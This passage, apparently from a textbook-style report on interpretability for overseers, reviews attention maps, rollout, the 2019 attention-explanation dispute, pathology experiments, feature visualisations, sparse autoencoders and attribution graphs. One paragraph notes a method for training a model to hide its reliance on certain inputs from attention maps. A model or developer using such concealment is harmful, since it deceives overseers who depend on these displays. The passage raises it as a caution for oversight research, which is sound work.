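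The value vectors support this explanation. Among separator tokens, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors and added little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also had shorter vectors for very common words, but its weights hardly varied with word frequency, so a reader of the attention map would miss the difference.

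An attention sink is a position that attracts large weights despite having little content. In image transformers, patches of plain background can behave similarly. Some designers therefore add register tokens, which represent no part of the image, so that the network can use these instead of background patches for its internal calculations. If a dark corner of an X-ray lights up on an attention map, the overseer has to consider that it may be a sink.

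Kobayashi and colleagues proposed displaying the length of αᵢⱼvⱼ instead of the weight alone. In a test on a German-to-English translation network, the lengths matched German words to their English counterparts more accurately than the weights did. Using lengths corrects the error in the marker example but leaves out direction. If one patch adds (3, 0) and another adds (−3, 0), both look important although they cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the next layer, so the length shows how much a patch adds to a head's output but not how much it changes the class score.

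### Combining heads and layers

A company that shows one map for a model with 144 heads has usually averaged some of the heads' maps. Suppose one of the 12 heads in a layer gives the marker a weight of 0.96 and the others give it zero. The average is 0.08, so if the pneumonia score depends mainly on that one head, the marker will look much less important than it is. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to give some heads more influence on the combined map, but the map then reflects a measure of effect as well as the attention weights.

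Layers cause a different problem, because information from different patches mixes from one layer to the next. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a repair called attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. It also allows for the residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to an item's old vector instead of replacing it. If A is a layer's grid of weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the grid in which every item draws only on itself, rollout uses

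Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

for each layer and multiplies the grids together, from the last layer back to the first.

Suppose a transformer has two layers. In the first, the lung patch gives 0.6 of its attention to the marker and 0.4 to itself, while the marker and the classification token each attend only to themselves. In the second, the classification token gives 0.8 of its attention to the lung patch and 0.2 to the marker. If the residual connection supplies half of each position's content, the lung patch gets 0.3 of its content from the marker in the first layer, and the classification token gets 0.4 from the lung patch and 0.1 from the marker in the second. The marker's total contribution to the classification token is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22.

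| | Lung patch | Marker | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the last layer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The ordinary map gives the lung patch four times as much weight as the marker. Rollout gives them almost equal weight, because much of the information the token received from the lung's position had come from the marker.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of links in a network and finds the maximum flow, as in Floridi's model of an account. For a single path with links of 0.4 and 0.3, rollout multiplies the weights to get 0.12, while attention flow takes the smaller weight, 0.3.

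They tested the methods on a small transformer that reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's real importance, they blanked out one word at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. They then compared the two rankings of the words in 2,000 sentences, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order:

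| | First layer | Third layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first layer, where each position still represents one word, the ordinary weights did well. By the third layer they were useless, and both repairs did much better. But the result didn't hold for a larger model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers compared the methods with gradients on 100 sentences there, none of the three correlations in the last layer exceeded 0.14. The same comparison on the verb task had given 0.54 for rollout.

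Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and whatever the network does between its attention steps. It also assumes that half of each new vector comes from the old one, whatever the real proportion is. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation contains, not for the exact changes in the transformer's vectors.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also doesn't depend on the category. Rollout would therefore produce identical maps for Rudin's husky and flute, so an overseer can't use it to find out why the model chose one category over another.

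For models that generate text, *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with a method that changes the attention weights and measures the effect on the output. On questions about a text, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the other method. On photographs, the scores were 43.6 and 65.5. Rollout also produced large false highlights at the last two patches of the image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rollout, which its inventors designed for a different kind of transformer. The scores measure agreement with labelled answers and objects, so they reflect plausibility more than faithfulness.

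### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights show why a model made a prediction. They mostly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions and then applies a single layer of attention. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognising diagnoses in hospital notes. They expected a faithful explanation to meet two conditions:

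- The weights agree with other measures of each word's importance.
- Very different weights would have produced a different prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. For recurrent networks on long film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with leaving words out. In simpler networks, where each word's vector depends on that word alone, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrent networks had lower correlations because they mix information from the whole text into every word's vector before the attention step. The later layers of a transformer have the same problem, since their input vectors are already mixed.

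"Attention is not Explanation" also reports what happened when the attention weights were replaced and the rest of the network was kept fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. A computer search could also find weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the replacement highlighted "was", yet the prediction was the same. The main exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

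The argument from these replacements is roughly as follows:

1. If an attention map faithfully shows why a model made a prediction, very different weights would have led to a different prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights lead to the same prediction.
3. Therefore the attention maps for these texts do not faithfully show why the model made its predictions.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from replaced weights. They objected to the first premise because a prediction may have several explanations, so finding a second one doesn't make the first false. They also thought the evidence for the second premise was too easy to produce, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them.

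Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They scored the models with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. On news topics this hardly mattered (0.960 instead of 0.964), but on diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They argued that tasks which don't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything.
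- **New random starts.** They trained eight more models from different starting values. On short film reviews the weights stayed similar, but on notes from patients without diabetes they varied a lot even though nobody was trying to change them.
- **A simpler network as a test.** They gave the weights to a network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original model.
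- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. When the simpler network used the adversary's weights, its score on diabetes was only 0.503. On anaemia, however, these weights were as good as the originals.

The main results of both papers could be right. Suppose the recurrent step has put the same information into the vectors of two words, so that each would give a score of 2 by itself. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and so do any other weights that sum to 1. The prediction then doesn't depend on the weights, as Jain and Wallace found for many texts. Training may still have given the larger weight to the word that is more useful for the task, which would explain why the weights helped the simpler network.

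The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones and think the objection fails if plausible ones are enough. An overseer needs a faithful one, since she wants to know what this classifier's score depends on, so for her purpose the results favour Jain and Wallace. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter say that, given their trained adversaries, anyone looking for the one true account of a prediction should be cautious.

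The dispute covers fewer kinds of model than the papers' titles suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that it mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention step, not transformers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes attempts to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the adversaries did not end up with different attention weights.

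*The elephant in the interpretability room* also describes a way to train a model to give little attention weight to certain forbidden words while still relying on them. A company could use such a method to hide its classifier's dependence on a marker, which gives overseers another reason for caution.

### Removing tissue from a slide

Pathologists' slides allow a more direct test. A digital slide is so large that software cuts it into many small patches, and a ready-made network turns each patch into a vector. A second model gives each patch an attention weight, takes the weighted sum of the vectors and makes one prediction for the whole slide. This model doesn't depend on the order or number of patches, so researchers can remove some without filling the gaps with grey or black. The usual version also has only one attention step, so each vector still describes a single patch when the model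 weights it. This should make its attention map easier to interpret than a transformer's.

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in a method called HIPPO, which removes patches from slides or adds them and measures how the prediction changes.

One of their experiments closely resembles the case of the marker in the corner. They put a blue square, like a stroke from a pathologist's pen, on every cancer-free slide in a collection of lymph node samples. A model trained on these slides classified the test slides perfectly, and its attention map for slides with cancer strongly highlighted the tumours. But removing the tumours didn't change the predictions, because the model was relying on the absence of a blue square. An attention map can't highlight something absent, and its weights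 must still be assigned to parts of the image. An overseer who saw this map would have approved the model, even though its predictions didn't depend on the tumours.

Ordinary models' predictions, too, did not always depend on the tumour. One model classified all the original test slides correctly. After the researchers removed every patch that touched a tumour, it still classified 27 per cent of the 49 slides that had contained one as cancerous. This fell to 12 per cent when they also removed about a millimetre of surrounding tissue, which the tumour may have altered. When they instead added a single small tumour patch to each of 80 healthy slides, the model missed it in 33 of them.

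The researchers also studied models that predict a patient's risk of death. For slides with a high predicted risk, they removed the 1 per cent of patches with the largest attention weights. In 45 per cent of the melanoma slides and 40 per cent of the breast cancer slides, those patches had been lowering the predicted risk. Attention weights are never negative, so a map doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the score.

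A third task was to detect a genetic mutation in brain tumours. The researchers took 38 slides in which the model had missed the mutation and removed from each the 20 per cent of patches with the largest attention weights. This corrected 16 per cent of the errors. Removing patches chosen by HIPPO's search corrected 76 per cent. With a transformer, the figures were 18 per cent for the weights in the last layer, 27 per cent for rollout and 82 per cent for the search. The search had an advantage because it chooses patches by their effect on the prediction, which the comparison also measures. Still, the low figures for attention show that the errors usually didn't depend on the highlighted patches alone.

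An attention map also helped Kaczmarzyk and colleagues explain one error. A model had missed the cancer on a slide, and its map highlighted fatty tissue. When the researchers removed the fat, the model detected the cancer, which supported the hypothesis they had drawn from the map. They then added the same fat to the 48 other slides with cancer, but this made each of five models miss only one to five cases. They acknowledge that some of their altered slides may show tissue that could not exist.

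A larger comparison, *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested six kinds of heatmap on pathology models with different designs and tasks. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that tests single patches consistently did better than attention maps.

In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of the map. During training, they measured how much the attention weights contributed to the prediction and rewarded a larger contribution. They report that, in example slides, removing the patches with the largest weights lowered the model's confidence more than it lowered an ordinary model's. If this holds more widely, this training could make attention maps more faithful, but an overseer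 would have to know that the company had used it.

*CPathOGen* (2026) and *SCALE* (2026) generate altered tissue images and measure how the prediction changes, to find out which features of a highlighted patch matter. *SCALE* describes attention maps as showing where the evidence for a prediction is concentrated, but the experiment with the blue square shows that they can fail to show this.

### The "where" that the weights answer

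An attention map shows exactly which positions a head took value vectors from, and in what proportions, when it updated a given item in a particular layer and run. In the first layer, these positions are also places in the X-ray, but in later layers they are only places in the network.

The proportions are correct only if the program displays the weights without rescaling them. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) rescaled them for its heatmaps so that the smallest weight on a slide became 0 and the largest 1, and *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) does the same. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches with weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011. The model weights the patches almost equally, but the heatmap runs from the darkest colour to the brightest. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports that rescaled attention maps of tumour-free slides always contained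 strongly highlighted regions. An overseer who receives such a map should ask for the original weights and which layer and head they came from.

The engineer can also use the map to decide what to test, as the researchers did with the fatty tissue. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* uses attention maps as a preliminary tool, then tests whether removing tissue changes the prediction. She should cover some dark patches as well as the bright ones, since a patch with a small weight may have a long value vector.

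## Feature visualisations

Engineers repairing the company's classifier need to know what its units respond to, which saliency maps and attention maps don't usually show. For unit 212, the feature visualisation program generated an image full of small bright letters. If the unit detects markers, the engineers may want to switch it off, but whether they should depends on how the program made the image and how much of the unit's behaviour the image leaves out.

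### From noise to a picture

Researchers call the method activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described what became the standard version in *Feature Visualization*. Let a(x) be the unit's activation for an image x, let R(x) measure how unnatural the image is, and let λ set the weight of this penalty. The program looks for the image with the highest value of

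a(x) − λR(x).

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and, at each step, uses the gradient of the quantity being optimised to change every pixel. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

The researcher also has to choose what to maximise, which for a category such as "dog" could be the class score or the probability. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other categories less likely, so the picture may contain little that looks like a dog. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that maximising class scores gave better-looking images. That is a sensible reason to prefer class scores, but a better-looking image doesn't necessarily describe the network more accurately.

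### How the penalty shapes the picture

Without a penalty, the program mostly produces noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't occur in real photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images designed to fool a network. Researchers therefore restrict the search, and each restriction changes the resulting image in its own way.

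One simple approach penalises the total difference between neighbouring pixels. This removes noise but also discourages genuine edges, so a unit that detects fine print may get a blurred picture. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep activating the unit. A third approach uses a second model trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer may not be able to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

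The way the program takes its steps can also affect the picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by adjusting the image's colours and wave patterns instead of its separate pixels. They could not tell whether this only made the search faster or also changed which picture it found. To find out what the penalty contributed to the letters, the engineers can repeat the search with several values of λ and see what stays the same.

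### A unit with two roles

Suppose that unit 212 has the activation

a = max(3u, 2v),

where u is the amount of bright lettering in the X-ray and v is the amount of cloudy lung texture, both between 0 and 1. The highest possible activation is 3, which requires u = 1. Cloudy texture adds nothing at that point, and any penalty on the image is a reason to leave it out. The best picture therefore shows lettering alone.

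Suppose 100 of the engineers' 1,000 test X-rays contain lettering, with u = 1, and the other 900 contain none. In those 900, the activation is 2v, so it depends only on the cloudy texture. The same would be true of every X-ray at the overseer's hospital, which prints no marker. If the engineers switched off the unit because of its picture, they might remove part of the classifier's response to the disease.

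The picture also depends on the penalty and the starting noise:

- **Penalty.** Suppose a full amount of lettering has a roughness of 4 and a full amount of cloudy texture has a roughness of 1. With λ = 0.1, lettering scores 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and cloudy texture 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so the best picture shows lettering. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 3 − 2 = 1 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it shows cloudy texture.
- **Starting noise.** Even without a penalty, if the noise happens to have u = 0.1 and v = 0.3, then 3u is 0.3 and 2v is 0.6. Slightly more lettering would change nothing, so the program raises v to 1 and stops at an activation of 2, although 3 was possible.

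Real networks contain units like this. *Feature Visualization* describes one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The researchers found this by generating several pictures at once and rewarding the program for making them different. For another unit, a single picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The varied pictures included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, though one showed a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

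Rewarding variety can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. It may also fail to reveal a second role. In the invented example, making a picture of cloudy texture loses one point of activation, so the program will do it only if the reward for variety is more than one point.

A feature visualisation shows what activates a unit most under a particular penalty. The engineers want to know what the unit does in the model, which also depends on what usually activates it and how its activation affects the score. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that earlier work on visualising neurons did not show how those neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

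### Synthetic pictures and photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes these synthetic pictures in the same way as photographs. They made pictures for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, a network that recognises objects. Each of these units stands for one category, so it is clear what the unit is meant to detect. If the picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

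They scored how similar two images were by comparing their activations in each layer. A score of 1 means that the images are as similar as two photographs from the same category, and 0 means that they are only as similar as photographs from different categories. In the first two thirds of the layers, feature visualisations scored about 0 when compared with photographs of their own category. The score rose in the last third.

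Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that synthetic pictures and photographs may differ in simple features such as edges, but they found that the mismatch continued into the middle layers, where they expected some similarity. This is a good reason to distrust visualisations of last-layer units. It is weaker evidence about early-layer units, because the image passes through far fewer layers before reaching them. The main comparison also covers only one network.

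### What the most exciting image can guarantee

Two different units can have exactly the same feature visualisation. Let m be the strength of a marker and l the cloudiness of the lungs, both between 0 and 1, and consider

- unit A: a = 0.9m + 0.1l
- unit B: a = 0.1m + 0.9l

Both units have their highest activation, 1, for an X-ray with a full-strength marker and completely cloudy lungs, and their lowest, 0, for an X-ray with neither. But for an X-ray with a marker and clear lungs, unit A's activation is 0.9 and unit B's is only 0.1. Someone who has seen only the two extreme images can't tell the units apart.

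Geirhos and colleagues proved a general limit on how well feature visualisations can guarantee predictions of a unit's activation. They assume that a person has perfect pictures of the images that excite a unit most and least, knows both activations, and has to predict the activation for a new image. If she ignored the pictures and always guessed the value halfway between the two activations, she would never be wrong by more than half the range. If all she knows about the unit is that it belongs to a neural network, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. She can't even be sure whether the new activation will be closer to the highest value or the lowest. Guarantees are possible only if she already knows that the unit is very simple, for instance that its activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

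Like the theorem about complete and linear saliency methods, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often real pictures mislead people. It also assumes that the person has only the two pictures, whereas an engineer can look at photographs that excite the unit to different degrees. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and they recommend always combining them with other methods.

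### Top-activating texts for language models

Text consists of separate words, so a program can't improve it in tiny steps as it does an image. For language models, researchers usually collect existing passages that strongly activate a unit, and some call these collections feature visualisations too. Real passages avoid the problem of unnatural images, but the strongest examples can still show only one of a unit's roles, just as the 20 X-rays that activate unit 212 most would all contain lettering.

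Single neurons in language models often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a proposed explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction.

To find these directions, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's activations a into a much longer list of numbers fᵢ, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from them. If â is the rebuilt version and each feature's direction has length 1, training minimises

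‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most features at zero, so a penalty again helps determine what people see. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract interpretable features from a small language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same with Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder in the later paper had about 34 million features, but 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of 10 million words and word pieces.

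Templeton and colleagues display examples from the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly. For one feature, nearly all the strongest examples mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers say such examples only suggest an interpretation, and they also try to show that the bridge is reliably present whenever the feature is active and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

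To test the first claim, the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations fitted the proposed interpretations well, but weaker ones less so. The bridge feature, for example, was weakly active for other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers had chosen these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the result can't be generalised to the whole collection.

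Sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active when its subject is present, was harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 passages mention the bridge. If the feature is active for only 600 of them, its top 20 examples could look the same as if it were active for all 1,000. Switching off the feature to make the model ignore the bridge would then have no effect on the other 400 passages.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature from a model that sorts news by topic. The examples that activate the feature most strongly concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones mention troops, an attack, a threat from Pakistan and a prime minister's return to politics. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would give the feature too narrow a name.

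The features themselves may also be artefacts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every X-ray with pneumonia had a marker and no other X-ray did, an autoencoder could combine the marker and the pneumonia in one feature.

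*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a problem that arises when one direction in a layer is much stronger than all the others. Suppose this direction accounts for 10,000 units of squared activation and everything else for 100. An autoencoder that rebuilds only the strong direction gets 99 per cent of the total right and misses the rest. The paper also found that selecting features whose removal has a large effect on the model often yields ones that mostly rebuild the dominant direction and depend on the random starting values of training. A large effect therefore isn't enough to show that a feature is a stable part of the model. Handling the dominant direction separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible in the affected models.

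### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another while a model processes a particular text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build it from a replacement model. They train features to imitate the layers that process each word's position separately, then replace those layers with the features. For a given text, they copy the original model's attention weights and add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.

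The arrow from one feature to another has the strength

activation of the first feature × weight between the two.

The strengths of the arrows pointing to a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less influential parts. By default, it typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, with a 20 per cent reduction in the share of behaviour explained. People then name the features, mostly from the texts that activate them most, and group related ones by hand.

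Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The attribution graph shows one path in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin", and a more direct path that bypasses Texas. To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state was a real intermediate step, because the researchers changed the model itself and its answer changed as predicted.

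Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. They treat every graph as a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model and the original may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the two agree:

- In a small 18-layer model, replacing the layers with features left the most likely next word unchanged for 50 per cent of the test texts. The researchers had left out texts that the original model found easy or got wrong.
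- The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model.
- When they changed the same activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

With the error nodes included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for the text under study. This is true by construction, so it doesn't show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

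The graphs also leave out the reasons for the attention weights. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced its answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

By default, the graphs show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why these features were inactive, but the graph doesn't include them unless the researcher already suspects them. Attention maps have a similar gap, as the experiment with the blue square showed.

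Naming features from examples also leads to mistakes. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, because the texts in which it was active continued with a 5. It responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but not to 7 + 8. They could check this because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list every case. They also looked for a single feature that makes the model say "during", using 12 texts that it completes with this word, but no such feature was active for all 12.

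Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since reported replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these displays. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that read both images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final diagram from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human labour.

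The same paper describes how Hanna and Ameisen test whether a language model plans a rhyme in advance. Their test has two conditions, either of which could fail: a feature must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and changing the feature must change the word. Lindsey and colleagues had found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model wrote the other poems without planning ahead or whether their replacement model lacked the features that would have shown the planning.

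## What people learn from the displays in experiments

Suppose the engineers have studied the picture of bright letters for unit 212. They could test how much they learned from it by guessing which of two new X-rays activates the unit more, then measuring the unit's activation for each. Researchers have run similar experiments with thousands of people, using feature visualisations and saliency maps. The results depend heavily on what people had to guess and what help the comparison group received.

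### Guessing what excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten people pairs of photographs and asked which one strongly excites a given unit of Inception-V1. One photograph came from those that excite the unit most and the other from those that excite it least, so the question was about as easy as possible. People answered with help from feature visualisations for the unit, with help from other photographs that excite it very strongly or very weakly, or with no help.

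Without help, people did little better than guessing. They were right 82 per cent of the time with feature visualisations and 92 per cent with photographs. With photographs, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident.

People therefore do learn something about a unit from feature visualisations. If they were equally reliable on every question, 82 per cent accuracy with visualisations would mean a gain of about 0.32 of the one bit available. The 92 per cent accuracy with photographs, which researchers had included only as a simple baseline, would mean a gain of about 0.60, almost twice as much.

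In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 per cent against 91. When people had only one picture to help them, the gap narrowed to 64 against 73. Participants who knew this type of network did no better than laypeople. Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between units that look especially easy to interpret and randomly chosen ones.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as explanations, because people had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to show how a network treats natural images. This reply applies to the overseer's case, since the hospital will give the classifier real X-rays. But photographs have a weakness that this experiment didn't test. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so a set of dog photographs may not reveal which of the two excites the unit. A synthetic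 picture could in principle isolate the eye.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this supposed advantage. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a plain colour. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. People had to say which copy still excites the unit more, which is the engineer's covered-marker test applied to a unit. The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them only one kind of help:

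| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, or a mixture of both | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Someone who knows nothing about the unit can score 63 per cent by always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible. Carelessness probably does not explain the low scores, since the paper's two first authors, who designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the recruits. The task may have been too coarse. The large square covering part of each copy often hides several features, so even someone who knew exactly what activates the unit might have had trouble choosing.

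Accuracy also varied between units. People did well on one that apparently responds to a yellow and black pattern, but were close to chance on most others.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the simpler task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. The networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. People given photographs to help them were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers compared the two. Larger networks were no easier to understand, and the newest designs in the comparison were slightly harder.

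Feature visualisations from one network trained to resist adversarial examples were clearly more useful than those from the ordinary version, though photographs were still much more helpful. The improvement supports the idea that the problem lies partly in the networks and not only in the method.

The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. Instead of the most extreme photographs, people compared ones that were a little less extreme, at about the ninety-ninth percentile of the unit's activation. Accuracy fell close to 50 per cent with feature visualisations, and it also fell sharply with photographs.

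This matters more to the engineers than the 82 per cent from the easy task, because few X-rays at the overseer's hospital will activate unit 212 as strongly as its best picture does. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder photographs might have activated the units for a different reason than the extreme ones. They found no separate peak in the distribution of activations that would suggest this, but a unit with two roles need not produce two peaks, so this is still possible.

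Such experiments are also expensive. Testing each of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 would take over 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. The researchers published their data so others could develop an automatic substitute for human readers.

### Guessing what a classifier will answer

The corresponding test for saliency maps is whether people can predict the classifier's answer to a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants first studied images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers to new images without seeing maps. Hiding the maps mattered because a map can reveal the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

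The researchers used three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier decided by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The classifier had learned to sort leaves in a way that is hard for non-experts to discover.
- **Everyday photographs.** The classifier had labelled half of the images wrongly, and people had to work out when it would fail.

One group saw no maps. A control group saw maps that highlight whatever is visually striking in an image, whichever classifier someone is studying. Averaged over three rounds, the percentages of correct predictions were:

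| Maps shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Visually striking areas | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

The first column is the best evidence in favour of saliency maps. A classifier that relies on snow has the same kind of fault as one that relies on a marker. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the control maps did not help, so the benefit came from what the Grad-CAM maps showed about this classifier. An earlier experiment with huskies and wolves asked people whether they trusted the model before and after they saw explanations. The prediction task is a better test, because people's trust can change without their understanding the model.

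Every method helped with leaves. Even the plain gradient, whose noisy maps many people dislike, raised accuracy by about 10 points. With everyday photographs, no method did much better than having no map. Each group had about 30 people, so the small differences in that column could be due to chance.

The same methods succeeded on two tasks and failed on the third. Colin and colleagues found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict when a map would be useful. Better predictors were how complicated the map looked and how hard it was to tell *what* the classifier was using in the highlighted area. The examples fit this finding. When a map highlights the snow around a wolf, most people can name what the classifier is using, but when it highlights a whole dog, they don't know which of the dog's features led to the wrong label.

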